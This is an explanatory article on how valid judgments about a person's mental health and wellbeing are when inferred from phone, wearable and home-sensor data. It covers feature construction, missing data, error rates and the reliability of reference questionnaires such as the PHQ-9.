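# How valid are judgments about a person's wellbeing inferred from phone, wearable and smart-home data?

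## What passive traces are and how a judgment is made from them

Phones, watches and sensors in the home record movement, sleep, device use and room activity while people go about their day. Researchers, companies and, more recently, AI agents (language models that can call tools, query data and act over several steps) use these records to judge whether a person is depressed, ill, in danger or fine. The same record can have several explanations. If a phone stays at home from morning until night and counts almost no steps, its owner may be low and avoiding people, have the flu, or be spending a day off reading. She may also have gone out and forgotten the phone. The log is consistent with all of these, and a system that reports on her wellbeing must pick one or return no answer.

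Clinicians face the same difficulty with real records. In *Beyond Detection*, Adler, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed 20 US mental health clinicians the data of four people from a study of smartphones and depression. One person's depression score fell over time while the share of the day spent at home rose, the opposite of what earlier research would suggest. The researchers chose the case for that reason, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is. One clinician wondered whether staying in kept the patient's anxiety down, in which case the improvement would partly reflect avoidance. Another, looking at a patient whose score and time at home had both risen, still did not want to equate going out with health. Only nine of the 20 felt that the home data improved their understanding of the first patient. The clinicians were generally more willing to use such data to start a conversation with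 a patient than to decide on treatment, but a judgment made from the log alone involves no such conversation.

### Passive data and digital phenotyping

A passive trace is a record of behaviour or physiology that a device makes without the person entering anything. The term follows a distinction made in a paper on Beiwe, a research platform for smartphone data. *New Tools for New Research in Psychiatry* (Torous, Kiang and colleagues, 2016) separates passive data, such as GPS traces and call logs, from active data, such as survey answers and voice samples, which require the participant to do something. The same paper introduced "digital phenotyping" as the "moment-by-moment quantification of the individual-level human phenotype" in everyday surroundings, using phones and other personal devices. A phenotype is the set of a person's observable characteristics, here mostly behaviour and symptoms.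 The paper distinguishes digital phenotyping from momentary self-report (also called ecological momentary assessment), in which people answer a brief survey several times a day. Digital phenotyping can include surveys, but its main purpose is to collect large amounts of behavioural data passively.

The best-known early example, *StudentLife* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2014), followed 48 students from a programming class at Dartmouth College through a ten-week term. An app used the phone's accelerometer, microphone, light sensor, GPS and Bluetooth to estimate how long each student slept, moved about and was near conversation. The students also answered short questions on mood and stress during the day. Before and after the term, they filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire on depressive symptoms over the past two weeks, scored from 0 to 27. (Many later studies use the PHQ-8, which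 drops the item on suicidal thoughts.) Students who slept less, or who were near fewer daytime conversations, tended to have higher PHQ-9 scores, with correlations between −0.36 and −0.40.

That result started a field, and *PULSE* (2026), which describes an agent system for cancer survivors, traces its line of work back to it. But the result is weak evidence for judging an individual. A correlation of −0.40 accounts for about 16% of the variation in scores between students. Only eight of the 40 students with a score at the start of term reached 10, where the moderate range begins. With many features, times of day and questionnaires to compare, some correlations of this size would appear by chance.

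*StudentLife* also had to deal with phones left behind. Of the 48 students, 37 carried the study phone in addition to their own. When the researchers detected that a student had left the study phone in the dorm or switched it off, they removed those data. This was reasonable in a study of behaviour, but the correlations therefore describe periods when phone and student were together. A product in ordinary use also has to deal with periods when they are apart.

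Most later studies have been similar in scale. Dumas, Hokayem and colleagues (2026), in *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions*, reviewed 65 studies that relied on smartphone sensors alone and found a median sample of 52 participants and a median duration of eight weeks.

### From sensor to action

A judgment about the woman whose phone stayed at home passes through a chain of sensor, feature, reference label, model, threshold, report and action. Software reduces the sensor's raw position readings to a number called a feature, such as hours at home. To find out what that number means for health, researchers need a reference label, which is a questionnaire score, diagnosis or recorded event they can check the inference against. Of the 65 studies that Dumas and colleagues reviewed, 41 used clinical rating scales such as the PHQ-9, 18 used momentary self-report and nine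 used clinician-confirmed diagnoses. Some studies used more than one kind of label.

A model then learns how features relate to labels from people who have both, and gives each new person or day a score. Someone must choose the threshold that turns this score into a yes or no. A lower threshold catches more people in trouble but raises more false alarms. The label often depends on a threshold too. If a study counts a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more as depression, it puts students who score 9 and 10 in different classes even though they differ by only one point.

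The report is whatever reaches a person, such as a coloured dot, an alert or a paragraph written by a language model. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* that language models may supply causes that the data do not support. The action might be a phone call, a home visit, a change of medication or nothing. Newer systems merge some of these steps. In *OAK-Mind* (2026), a group of language-model agents infers changes in mental health from passive traces without a training stage. Such a system still needs reference labels so that people can measure how often it is right.

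A good deal of interpretation enters when a measured feature is turned into a behavioural marker. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualization From the Sensors to Suicide-Related Outcomes*, sorted 14 studies of suicide risk into four layers: sensor, low-level feature, behavioural marker and outcome. They define a low-level feature as a measured quantity that needs no interpretation, and a marker as a psychological or clinical reading of one or more features. Time at home appears in two of the studies. In one it contributes to markers of withdrawal, social connectedness and anhedonia (loss of pleasure), while in the other it is part of a general change in daily activity. For five of the 14 studies, Kim and colleagues had to coin a marker themselves. They also warn that a drop in social contact can signal a crisis in one person and an ordinary week in another. *Artificial intelligence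 in psychiatry*, a 2026 review, states more generally that behavioural signals from passive sensing "are not inherently psychiatric".

### States, conditions and events

Systems that use similar traces may judge quite different things. A state, such as a mood or a spell of stress, can pass within hours. A condition, such as depression or an infection, lasts longer and has diagnostic criteria. An event, such as a fall or a relapse requiring hospital care, happens at a time that someone can record.

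*StudentLife* measured both momentary states and a condition, depression. They overlapped only partly, with students' momentary stress reports correlating at 0.41 with their PHQ-9 depression scores at the end of term. In *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning*, Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025) excluded studies of only mood or stress because these do not by themselves reflect a clinical diagnosis. In practice, a questionnaire score used as the label for a condition can reflect a momentary state instead. One clinician told Adler and colleagues that a 12-year-old who answers a questionnaire about the past two weeks on a bad day can look like a candidate for an intensive treatment programme.

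Predicting an event also involves a time window. One study in the review by Kim and colleagues tried to predict suicide attempts, psychiatric admissions and emergency visits in the following week. The review also cites evidence that episodes of heightened suicidal thinking often last only one to three hours, which a weekly average of hours at home could easily hide.

An all-clear from a model applies only to what the model was trained to predict. A model trained on PHQ-8 depression scores may correctly find no depression in a woman who has slipped in her bathroom and cannot get up, but her family would be mistaken to conclude from this that she is fine.

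### What it takes for a judgment to be valid

People often ask whether a wearable is "clinically validated". *Modernizing and designing evaluation frameworks for connected sensor technologies in medicine* (2020) notes that some groups use "validated" to mean compliance with quality regulations, while others mean accuracy of measurement. For judgments about wellbeing, it is clearer to ask whether the trace measures what its user claims, whether the result holds for other people, and whether it is good enough for the decision at hand.

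In *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020) divide the evaluation of a measurement into three stages. Verification tests the sensor on the bench, for instance by shaking an accelerometer at a known acceleration. Analytical validation tests the algorithm on people against a trusted measurement, such as by comparing a watch's estimate of sleep onset with polysomnography, the overnight recording used in sleep laboratories. Clinical validation tests whether the resulting number identifies or predicts a meaningful clinical state in a defined population and use.

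Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. A phone can locate itself to within a few metres and give an exact figure for hours spent at home, but that figure may still have little to do with depression. *OAK-Mind* cites a prospective study in which objectively measured smartphone and social media use had generally small and nonsignificant associations with people's later depression and anxiety. The reference measure used to check an inference can also be weak. Goldsack and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks because, in their view, it means only the best measurement that experts currently agree on.

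Whether a result can be expected to hold for other people depends on how the researchers tested the model. A model trained on some weeks of a person's data may do well on that person's remaining weeks because it has learned their individual habits. A participant-level split prevents this by testing the model only on people whose data was not used in training. External validation is a stricter test that uses data from a separate source. Shen and colleagues found external validation in one of 42 studies.

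Models in such tests are usually scored by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random case above a random non-case, where 0.5 is guessing. Adler and colleagues contrast an AUC of 0.81 for detecting depression among undergraduates at one location with 0.55 in a larger sample from across the United States. These figures come from separate studies, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much performance drops when the population changes.

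How accurate an inference needs to be depends partly on what is at stake in the decision. In Goldsack and colleagues' example, the accuracy of heart rate data matters greatly for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in high-risk patients, but much less for following the resting pulse of healthy young athletes. Similarly, an inference from how much time someone spends at home may be good enough to suggest a walk but not to tell a daughter that she need not visit. *Digital and Immersive Technologies for Rehabilitation in Complex Psychosis*, a 2026 review, accepts that digital phenotyping can detect changes from a patient's own baseline, but advises against treating it as a validated early-warning system for relapse. Goldsack and colleagues also note that accuracy alone does not establish clinical utility, meaning whether using the tool improves health or provides useful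 information.

### Counting the errors

If a system with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80% screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 are depressed, it detects 70 of the depressed people and misses 30. Of the other 900, it correctly clears 720 and raises false alarms for 180. In total, it raises 250 alarms and clears 750 people.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all the people who have the problem | 100 of 1,000 = 10% |
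| Sensitivity | Share of real cases that the system detects | 70 of 100 = 70% |
| Miss rate | Share of real cases that the system does not detect | 30 of 100 = 30% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the problem whom the system clears | 720 of 900 = 80% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alarms that are correct | 70 of 250 = 28% |
| False omission rate | Share of all-clears that go to people with the problem | 30 of 750 = 4% |
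| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 75% |

Plain accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct, is 79% here. A system that judged everyone not depressed, without using any data, would reach 90% because most people are not depressed. Its balanced accuracy would be only 50%, the same as guessing, so balanced accuracy is the more useful of the two measures. The AUC is not in the table because it summarises the model's ranking across all possible thresholds. A study that reports only an AUC does not show how many depressed people the system would miss at the threshold in use.

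False reassurance is an explicit or implied all-clear about a person who is in fact unwell or in danger. An app that sends alerts implies an all-clear whenever it doesn't send one. In the example, 30 depressed people receive a false all-clear. They make up 4% of everyone who is cleared (the false omission rate) and 30% of everyone who is depressed (the miss rate). A daughter who receives an all-clear about her father needs the false omission rate, because she wants to know how likely the all-clear is to be wrong. A health service that plans to rely on the system to find depressed patients needs the miss rate, because it wants to know how many of them the system will miss. A company could truthfully advertise that 96% of its all-clears are correct even though its system clears 30% of depressed users. Since 10% of people in this group are depressed, the all-clear lowers the father's chance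 of being depressed from 10% to 4%.

The false omission rate also depends on the base rate, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In a clinic where 400 of 1,000 patients are depressed, the same system would miss 120 of them and correctly clear 480 of the other 600. One in five all-clears would then be wrong, even though the miss rate would still be 30%. When events are rare, nearly every all-clear is correct, even if the system misses most of the events.

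It also matters whether the figures are per person or per day. If the 80% specificity applies to a daily judgment, the system will wrongly flag a person who is not depressed on about one day in five, or roughly six times a month.

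## Turning sensor readings into descriptions of behaviour

Software computes a feature such as hours at home in several steps, and each step rests on an assumption about the person. The most common assumption is that the phone is wherever its owner is.

### Time at home and location entropy

*Mobile Phone Sensor Correlates of Depressive Symptom Severity in Daily-Life Behavior* (Saeb, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes how to turn GPS readings into a measure of time at home. An app recorded the phone's position every five minutes for two weeks. The researchers estimated speed from successive readings and set aside those above 1 km/h as travel. An algorithm then grouped the remaining readings into places, adding places until every reading was within 500 metres of the centre of its group. The researchers defined home as the place where the phone spent most of the time between midnight and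 6 a.m., provided it was also among the three most visited. Time at home was the share of stationary readings recorded there.

With a 500-metre radius, an afternoon at a nearby friend's flat can count as an afternoon at home. The midnight rule would classify a hospital ward as the home of a nurse who works nights, though Saeb and colleagues had no night-shift workers in their sample. The calculation also ignores missing readings. If a woman divides her time equally between home and an office where half the GPS readings fail, she will be recorded as spending 67% of her time at home instead of 50%.

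Researchers also compute location entropy, which measures how evenly a person spreads time across places:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of time spent at place i. In Saeb and colleagues' example, someone who spends 80% of the time at home and 20% at work has an entropy of −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.500. An even split gives 0.693, the maximum for two places, and a person who never leaves one place has an entropy of zero. Dividing entropy by the logarithm of the number of places gives normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.72 for the 80/20 split.

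The two versions can move in opposite directions. If the same person now spends 10% of the time at work and 10% at a gym, entropy rises to 0.64 but normalised entropy falls to 0.58. Neither version accounts for which place is home, so 80% at work and 20% at home gives the same result as the reverse. Forgetting the phone changes both. Someone who splits her time evenly between home and work but leaves the phone at home for half of her working hours will have a recorded split of 75/25 and an entropy of 0.56.

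The review *Digital health tools for the passive monitoring of depression* describes high entropy as spending more time in fewer places, which is the opposite of what the formula gives. In *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms*, Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues pooled studies of adults and found slightly lower entropy in people with more depressive symptoms. But in *Digital Phenotyping for Adolescent Mental Health*, Kadirvelu, Bellido Bel and colleagues (2025) found higher entropy among London pupils at high risk of emotional and behavioural problems, and suggested that it might reflect a lack of routine.

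*Inferring Mobility Measures from GPS Traces with Missing Data* (2016) tested GPS features directly using one volunteer, who carried a phone that recorded position almost continuously for a week. The researchers then deleted ten minutes in every twelve, filled the gaps by several methods and compared 15 daily measures with those from the full trace. As they lengthened the gaps, the estimated spread of the person's movements (the radius of gyration) became less accurate, while the maximum distance from home and the number of significant places remained accurate. Because the reference was the same phone's trace, the test could not detect errors that arise when the phone is not with its owner.

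Step counts from phones can also misstate how much people walk. Yi, Hart and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Environmental and Behavioral Drivers of Chronic Diseases Using Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping*, followed 2,394 adults, most of them from a cohort of nurses, and recorded an average of 1,046 steps a day, which is probably far too low. The app sampled movement for only 30 seconds in every 90, and a phone left on a table records no steps while its owner walks around. An earlier validation of the walking algorithm used 20 datasets, but these came from sensors on the thigh, waist, chest, arm or wrist, so it did not test phones left off the body.

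### Sleep

Software can estimate sleep from a phone by finding the longest stretch of the night with the screen off. It has to ignore times when a message lights up the screen, so Saeb and colleagues, who measured phone use rather than sleep, dropped any screen-on period shorter than 30 seconds. The method assumes that people use their phones until they fall asleep and pick them up soon after waking. If a man puts his phone down at eleven and lies awake until three, the software records four hours of sleep he didn't have. A wristband estimates sleep from stillness instead, and it makes the same mistake if he lies still. These errors matter most for people with insomnia, whose sleep a clinician would most want to know about.

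A small test of a motion sensor shows the size of such errors most clearly. *Experimental Assessment of Sleep-Related Parameters by Passive Infrared Sensors* (Casaccia, Braccili and colleagues, 2019) compared an infrared sensor above one healthy person's pillow with a commercial sensor under the mattress for 25 nights. The study's algorithm treated the last movement before 15 minutes of stillness as the moment the person fell asleep, and counted movement as an awakening only if it lasted at least five minutes.

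The two sensors agreed closely on sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep, with an uncertainty of 4.7%. The uncertainty was 23.9% for the time taken to fall asleep and 56.1% for awakenings. Only 17% of the awakenings the algorithm reported matched one in the mattress record, because people also move during light sleep. The sensors probably agreed closely on efficiency because a healthy sleeper is asleep for most of the night, so even large errors about the short waking periods barely change the ratio.

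The test was also easier than ordinary use because Casaccia and colleagues took the start and end of each night from the mattress sensor's app, so the infrared sensor did not have to detect when the person went to bed. The mattress sensor is also an imperfect reference. Casaccia and colleagues cite a study in which a sensor of this type agreed with polysomnography on about 77% of classifications of the person as awake, dreaming or in other sleep.

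### Calls and rooms

A call log lists the time, direction and length of each call, usually with the other person's number scrambled. Software counts the calls, minutes and distinct contacts, and researchers treat the totals as a measure of sociability. But if someone spends an hour on hold with an insurance company and then sees friends all evening, only the hour on hold is counted. Many people have also moved their conversations to messaging apps that leave nothing in the call log. To validate this measure, researchers would have to compare logged calls with all of a person's conversations on the same days, including those face to face.

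In the home, a passive infrared sensor on a wall or ceiling responds to changes in heat and reports only whether something moved. Developers use these signals to infer things such as a resident's location, walking speed, night-time activity and time out of the home (Uddin, Khaksar and Torresen, 2018, *Ambient Sensors for Elderly Care and Independent Living*). A simple program records the resident as being in the room where a sensor last fired until another one fires.

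The sensor cannot identify who moved. A partner's trips to the bathroom add to the resident's count, and a dog crossing the kitchen can make the morning look normal while its owner is ill in bed. A lack of movement is also ambiguous, because an empty room, a sleeper and a person who cannot get up off the floor all produce no signal. Casaccia and colleagues had four volunteers lie under a blanket and turn their heads, and the sensor detected 85% of the movements from about a metre away. Each volunteer was the only possible source of movement, so the figure does not account for movements attributed to the wrong person. Room sensors also miss everything that happens outdoors, so summaries written for relatives omit it too.

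### How much data goes missing

Some gaps in sensor data are deliberate. Continuous GPS would drain a battery within hours, so an app may record for one minute in ten. In *Sociodemographic characteristics of missing data in digital phenotyping*, Kiang, Chen and colleagues (2021) separate these planned gaps from readings that the app scheduled but never received. Across six studies with 211 participants, they estimated that 19% of scheduled accelerometer data and 27% of scheduled GPS data were missing at the start, and the losses grew slowly each week.

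Other studies lost more data. *Understanding the Predictors of Missing Location Data to Inform Smartphone Study Design* reports no location data for 63% of the intended hours. None of the 1.6 million day-long wearable recordings in *LSM-2* (2025) was complete. The average recording lacked 49% of its data, even after the researchers excluded those missing more than 80%.

Sensor data have gaps because people forget to charge their phones, refuse permissions or take off a watch to shower. Of the 103 pupils in Kadirvelu and colleagues' study, 36 enabled no sensors. One failure often removes several kinds of data at once. *Evaluating Deep Multivariate Imputation Models on Wearable Device Data* (2026) examined data from one person's Garmin watch. Whenever heart rate was missing, the interval between heartbeats was missing too, and the stress score was missing in 99% of those cases. Software therefore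 cannot rely on one of these measurements to reconstruct another.

A phone's operating system may also stop an app that its owner never opens. In *Understanding the Predictors of Missing Location Data*, location records were most complete in the hours around a completed survey, partly because opening the app restarted it. Location data that is collected automatically may therefore still depend on the person answering surveys, and it may stop if her mood drops so low that she no longer opens the app.

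Android phones and iPhones lose data in different ways, and studies disagree about which is worse. Kiang and colleagues found about a third less missing GPS data on iPhones than on Android phones. Halabi, Selvarajan and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Assessment of Multimodal Sensor Data Quality Collected Using Android and iOS*, examined 3,000 phones and found a median of 99% of GPS points missing on iPhones, against 42% on Android. The two studies measured missing data differently. Kiang and colleagues compared the readings received with those scheduled, while Halabi and colleagues counted points skipped within a recording, based on the phone's most frequent sampling interval. Halabi and colleagues acknowledge that a phone can deliver more GPS recordings overall and still have more missing points by their measure.

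Some features are available on only one platform. The app in Kadirvelu and colleagues' study could measure ambient light, background noise and app use only on Android, which 25 of the 103 pupils had. Ambient light was still among the five most important passive features in their model of overall risk. In *Feasibility and Acceptability of a Smartphone and Wearable Assessment Protocol for Adolescents*, a different app could record call status only on iPhones.

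Differences between phone platforms can also distort a model's inferences about people. Halabi and colleagues trained a classifier only on measures of data quality, such as noise and gaps, and it identified the type of phone with up to 98% accuracy. In their sample, 92% of iPhone users but only 74% of Android users had attended college or graduate school. A model that appears to infer health from sensor data may therefore be relying partly on differences between the people who own each type of phone.

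### Why gaps can make people look well

Suppose a woman takes 8,000 steps on each of 20 good days and 2,000 on each of ten bad days, an average of 6,000. She wears her watch on 18 of the good days but only three of the bad ones. The 21 recorded days average about 7,100 steps, and only one in seven is a bad day, compared with one in three of all 30 days. If software fills the nine gaps with her recorded average, the seven missing bad days will look ordinary, even if they were a single week she spent in bed.

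Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", meaning that the chance of a gap depends on the value that would have been recorded. The direction of the error depends on how the software handles the gaps. If it treats an unworn watch as a day with no steps, a healthy person who left the watch on the charger looks inactive. *A co-segmentation algorithm to predict emotional stress from passively sensed mHealth data* (2025) describes this downward bias, uses an algorithm to detect when people were not wearing the device, and then estimates the missing values. People look healthier than they are when they stop recording because they are ill and the software drops the gaps or fills them with typical values.

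People may stop recording because they are ill. Hurwitz, Connelly and colleagues (2026) studied 11,901 Fitbit users in the United States in *Population differences in wearable device wear time*. Users who reported depressive symptoms wore the device on a smaller share of days than those who did not, by 6 percentage points, and the gap was wider for more severe symptoms. For people diagnosed with major depression, the difference was 60 points.

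The larger figure needs caution because Hurwitz and colleagues counted an hour as worn only if the Fitbit recorded steps, so a person who spent the day in bed with the device on would seem not to be wearing it. The change in wear from before to after the diagnosis of a mental disorder also did not differ significantly from the change in people without one.

Whatever its cause, the difference strongly affects how much data a common cleaning rule removes. Many researchers discard days with less than ten hours of wear. In this sample, a rule that combined this threshold with limits on daily steps removed 74% of the days from people with major depression, the group the researchers wanted to study, and 21% of the days from people without it.

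Other evidence conflicts with this or is mixed. In *Remote Assessment of Disease and Relapse in Major Depressive Disorder (RADAR-MDD)*, a study of 623 people, those with high depressive symptoms at the start supplied about as much phone data as the rest. This compares different people, so it does not show whether a person supplies less data as their symptoms worsen. *Characterizing the clinical relevance of digital phenotyping data quality* (Torous, Staples and colleagues, 2018) followed 16 people with schizophrenia over time and found that worse symptoms were weakly associated with less accelerometer data but with more GPS data. Because these patterns differ, no single correction for missing data will suit every sensor and illness.

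### Attempts at repair

Hurwitz and colleagues tried several remedies on one question, how many fewer steps people with major depression take:

| Method | Share of days kept | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| Drop days that fail the ten-hour rule or the step limits | 73% | 999 fewer steps a day |
| Keep all days and adjust for hours worn | 100% | 796 fewer steps a day |
| Use steps per hour worn | 79% | 55 fewer steps an hour |
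| Match days with equal hours worn | 7% | 402 fewer steps a day (not statistically significant) |

Wear time still differed between the groups at every minimum tested, from one to ten hours. The true difference is unknown, so the comparison shows how much the answer depends on the method but not which method is right. Adjusting for wear may remove some of the inactivity that depression causes, because hours without steps count as unworn.

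Filling gaps in the data is riskier when the result is a judgment about one person. *mindLAMPVis as a Co-Designed Clinician-Facing Data Visualization Portal to Integrate Clinical Observations* describes a dashboard for clinicians who treat schizophrenia. One of its two filling methods repeats the last observed value until new data arrive, and the developers consider it the less accurate of the two. If a patient reports a good mood on Monday and then stops responding, the chart could show good moods all week.

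Smoothing can have the same effect even when no data are missing. Kadirvelu and colleagues gave their model the median of all of a pupil's readings up to each day, which reduces noise. But if a pupil spent three days in bed after 11 ordinary days, the median would still be an ordinary value.

Better methods of filling gaps use more of the person's own data. Yi and colleagues replaced missing journeys and pauses by resampling those the phone had recorded. Halabi, Alda and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder*, estimated missing sleep data from similar moments in the same patient's ring data. They excluded stretches with more than 20% missing, so their accuracy figures apply to well-recorded periods. They had already found that data from these patients were not missing at random, so the excluded stretches may have differed from the rest.

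Methods for filling gaps in sensor data can be tested only on data that someone recorded, a limit that better algorithms cannot remove. *OpenMHC* (2026), a public benchmark, hides parts of real wearable records in patterns modelled on removed devices, flat batteries and sensor faults, then scores how well a method restores the hidden data. If people take off their watches on their worst days, those days are not in the benchmark, and a method can score well without being tested on them.

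Researchers can instead treat gaps in the data as information. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, a 2026 review, recommends trying this and cites its authors' earlier work on obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which patients were more likely to recharge their devices and answer surveys when their symptoms were minimal. One of Torous and colleagues' participants stopped answering surveys three weeks before a psychotic relapse, but the phone kept recording nearly complete GPS and movement data, so checking only whether passive data were arriving would have missed the change.

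This finding comes from one patient, and Torous and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. Gaps in the data have many ordinary causes. *Mitigating data quality challenges in ambulatory wrist-worn wearable monitoring* reports that when one wristband's Bluetooth connection dropped, it lost data until the wearer restarted it by hand. An alarm triggered by every gap would go off for flat batteries and software updates as well as for crises.

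A more modest remedy is to show which data are missing. *Real-Time Smartphone Monitoring Assessments as a Cognitive Biomarker of Alzheimer Disease*, a 2026 study protocol, separates days with usable data, days with incomplete or poor data and days with none. If a monitoring system kept this distinction in its reports, a daughter could see that there had been no data on her father since Tuesday. She might then ring him, but she would have less reason to if the software had filled in the missing days with his average.

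## The questionnaires and diagnoses that inferences are checked against

Models reported to detect depression have usually learned to predict a questionnaire score. Gao, Ananthan and colleagues (2023), in *Critiquing Self-report Practices for Human Mental and Wellbeing Computing at Ubicomp*, reviewed 49 studies that used phones or wearables to infer mental states. In 46 of them, the reference label was people's own answers. A model trained on such answers is also judged against them, so if someone plays down their symptoms, a model that detects their depression is counted as wrong.

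### What the main labels measure

| Label | What it measures | Period | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-8 or PHQ-9 | How often the person reports symptoms of depression | Past two weeks | 0.82 when people answer the PHQ-9 twice |
| Momentary self-report | How the person feels when the phone prompts her | The moment, or the past few hours | 0.80 to 0.99 for differences between people, 0.48 to 0.74 for changes within one person |
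| Clinical interview | Whether the person meets the criteria for a diagnosis | Current episode | Kappa of 0.28 between two ordinary interviews, 0.84 between two ratings of one recorded interview |
| Hospital record | Whether the person received care | Date of the event | Depends on who seeks and gets care |

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences rather than error. *Charting the course of depression care* (Ajele and Idemudia, 2025) pooled eight studies in which 1,208 people answered the PHQ-9 twice, and the results varied widely. Some of the apparent error may be real change, because a person's mood can improve between the two occasions.

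Momentary self-reports measure differences between people much more reliably than changes within one person. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students*, reliability was 0.99 for differences between students, but 0.48 for changes in a student's positive mood and 0.59 for changes in negative mood. *Social Mismatch and Affective Wellbeing* reports a smaller gap, with reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.68 for changes within a person. Many answers together can show that a student generally feels low, but a single answer is weaker evidence that she feels worse than yesterday, which is what daily monitoring systems are meant to detect.

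The main advantage of asking about the present is that people don't have to remember. Stone, Schneider and Smyth (2022), in *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, explain that people who look back over a long period tend to fill gaps in memory with beliefs about themselves. But people asked about the present moment don't always answer about it. In a small study by Stone and colleagues, 68% of participants did after minimal training and 98% did after fuller training. The paper also describes a laboratory experiment in which groups exposed to more painful pressure did not give higher average pain ratings, because people rated each stimulus against the others they had felt. Nobody knows whether mood ratings work the same way. If they do, someone who has been low for months might rate a bad day as average.

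The reliability of a clinician's diagnosis depends on the interview. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) tested diagnoses from the American psychiatric manual by having two clinicians interview the same patient separately, using their usual methods. For major depression, their agreement had a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and it ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 across four sites. Post-traumatic stress disorder reached 0.67 in the same trials, so the design alone does not explain the low figure for depression. *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression* reports a higher kappa, 0.84, but its second rater watched recordings of structured interviews. Both raters therefore heard the same answers to the same questions, which removes most of the reasons two clinicians might disagree.

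Hospital records don't require interpreting anyone's answers, but they show when someone received care, not when they became ill. A person who relapses at home and never reaches a hospital will be counted as having stayed well.

### How accurately the PHQ-9 identifies depression

*Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) pooled individual data on 44,503 people from 100 studies. The best comparison comes from the 47 studies that used a semistructured interview, in which a trained clinician works through the diagnostic criteria and uses judgment. Against these interviews, a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more had a sensitivity and specificity of 85%. The PHQ-8 performs almost identically.

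In a group of 1,000 people of whom 100 have major depression, the questionnaire would flag 85 of the 100 and 135 of the other 900. A model that reproduced the questionnaire results perfectly would therefore be wrong about 61% of the people it classified as depressed, and would miss 15% of the people with major depression.

Real models add their own errors to those of the questionnaire. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80% against the PHQ-9. If its errors depend only on the questionnaire result, its sensitivity for major depression is 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 62.5%. The second term counts the depressed people whom the questionnaire missed but the model flags. Its specificity is likewise 72.5%. The model therefore misses 37.5% of people with major depression, compared with the 30% miss rate in the published result. The model could do better than this if its data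 contain signs of depression that the questionnaire misses, but a study with only PHQ-9 labels cannot show this.

The PHQ-9's measured accuracy also depends on which diagnostic interview it is compared with. Its sensitivity fell to 74% against a brief structured interview and 64% against longer ones designed for interviewers without clinical training. Negeri and colleagues attribute this to the interviews, which diagnose depression in a substantial number of people who don't have it. When the PHQ-9 correctly screens these people as negative, it is counted as missing a case. They also excluded people recruited in psychiatric settings, so the figures may not hold for studies of psychiatric patients.

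### How noisy labels limit apparent accuracy

Random error in either measurement weakens the correlation between them. The psychologist Charles Spearman described the effect in the early twentieth century:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of feature × reliability of label)

Assume that time at home has a true correlation of 0.50 with depression and is measured with a reliability of 0.70. The PHQ-9 has a reliability of 0.82, so measurement error would reduce the observed correlation to 0.50 × √(0.70 × 0.82), or about 0.38. Even a perfect correlation would appear as 0.76. If time at home were instead compared with one student's changes in positive mood, measured with a reliability of 0.48, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.29.

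This limit also applies to machine learning. *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions* tested models that predict behaviour from brain scans. Prediction accuracy was on average half as high when the target's reliability was 0.6 as when it was about 0.9. Accuracy fell more than the formula predicts, probably because the models were also trained on the noisy labels.

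Developers can fairly argue that noise in questionnaire scores makes a model look worse than it is, since some of its apparent errors are errors in the questionnaire. That argument doesn't extend to noise in the phone, wearable or smart-home data, which will still be present when the model is applied to a new person.

The formula covers only random error. If people regularly hide their symptoms, a model trained on their answers can learn to predict no symptoms on days when they have them, and still score well because it is checked against the same kind of answers. *Anxiety Detection Leveraging Mobile Passive Sensing* (2020), a pilot study of ten people, raises this concern about its own daily surveys. The researchers suspected that participants in a hurry left the default answers of no anxiety or depression, and that stigma kept others from reporting problems.

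Researchers can look for careless answers, though the signs are ambiguous. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) describes an audit that used a language model to search 750 transcripts for contradictions, such as a user who scored zero for sleep problems and then talked about sleeping badly. The audit also counted people who gave every item the same score, which may be a sign of carelessness, but an honest person with no symptoms would also enter all zeros.

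### Cutting the score at 10

Turning a PHQ-9 score into a yes or no at 10 discards most of its detail, so scores of 10 and 25 are treated the same. If scores follow a normal distribution, a cut-off with 20% of people above it multiplies any correlation with the score by 0.70. In *StudentLife*, where 20% of the students with a score at the start of term reached 10, a correlation of −0.40 would shrink to about −0.28, and the share of variation it accounts for would fall from 16% to 8%. These figures are a rough guide because real PHQ-9 scores bunch near zero.

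Measurement error also moves some people's scores across the cutoff of 10. With a reliability of 0.82 and a standard deviation of five points (another assumed value), the typical error is 5 × √(1 − 0.82), or about two points. Someone who would average 9 over many attempts would then score 10 or more about 40% of the time.

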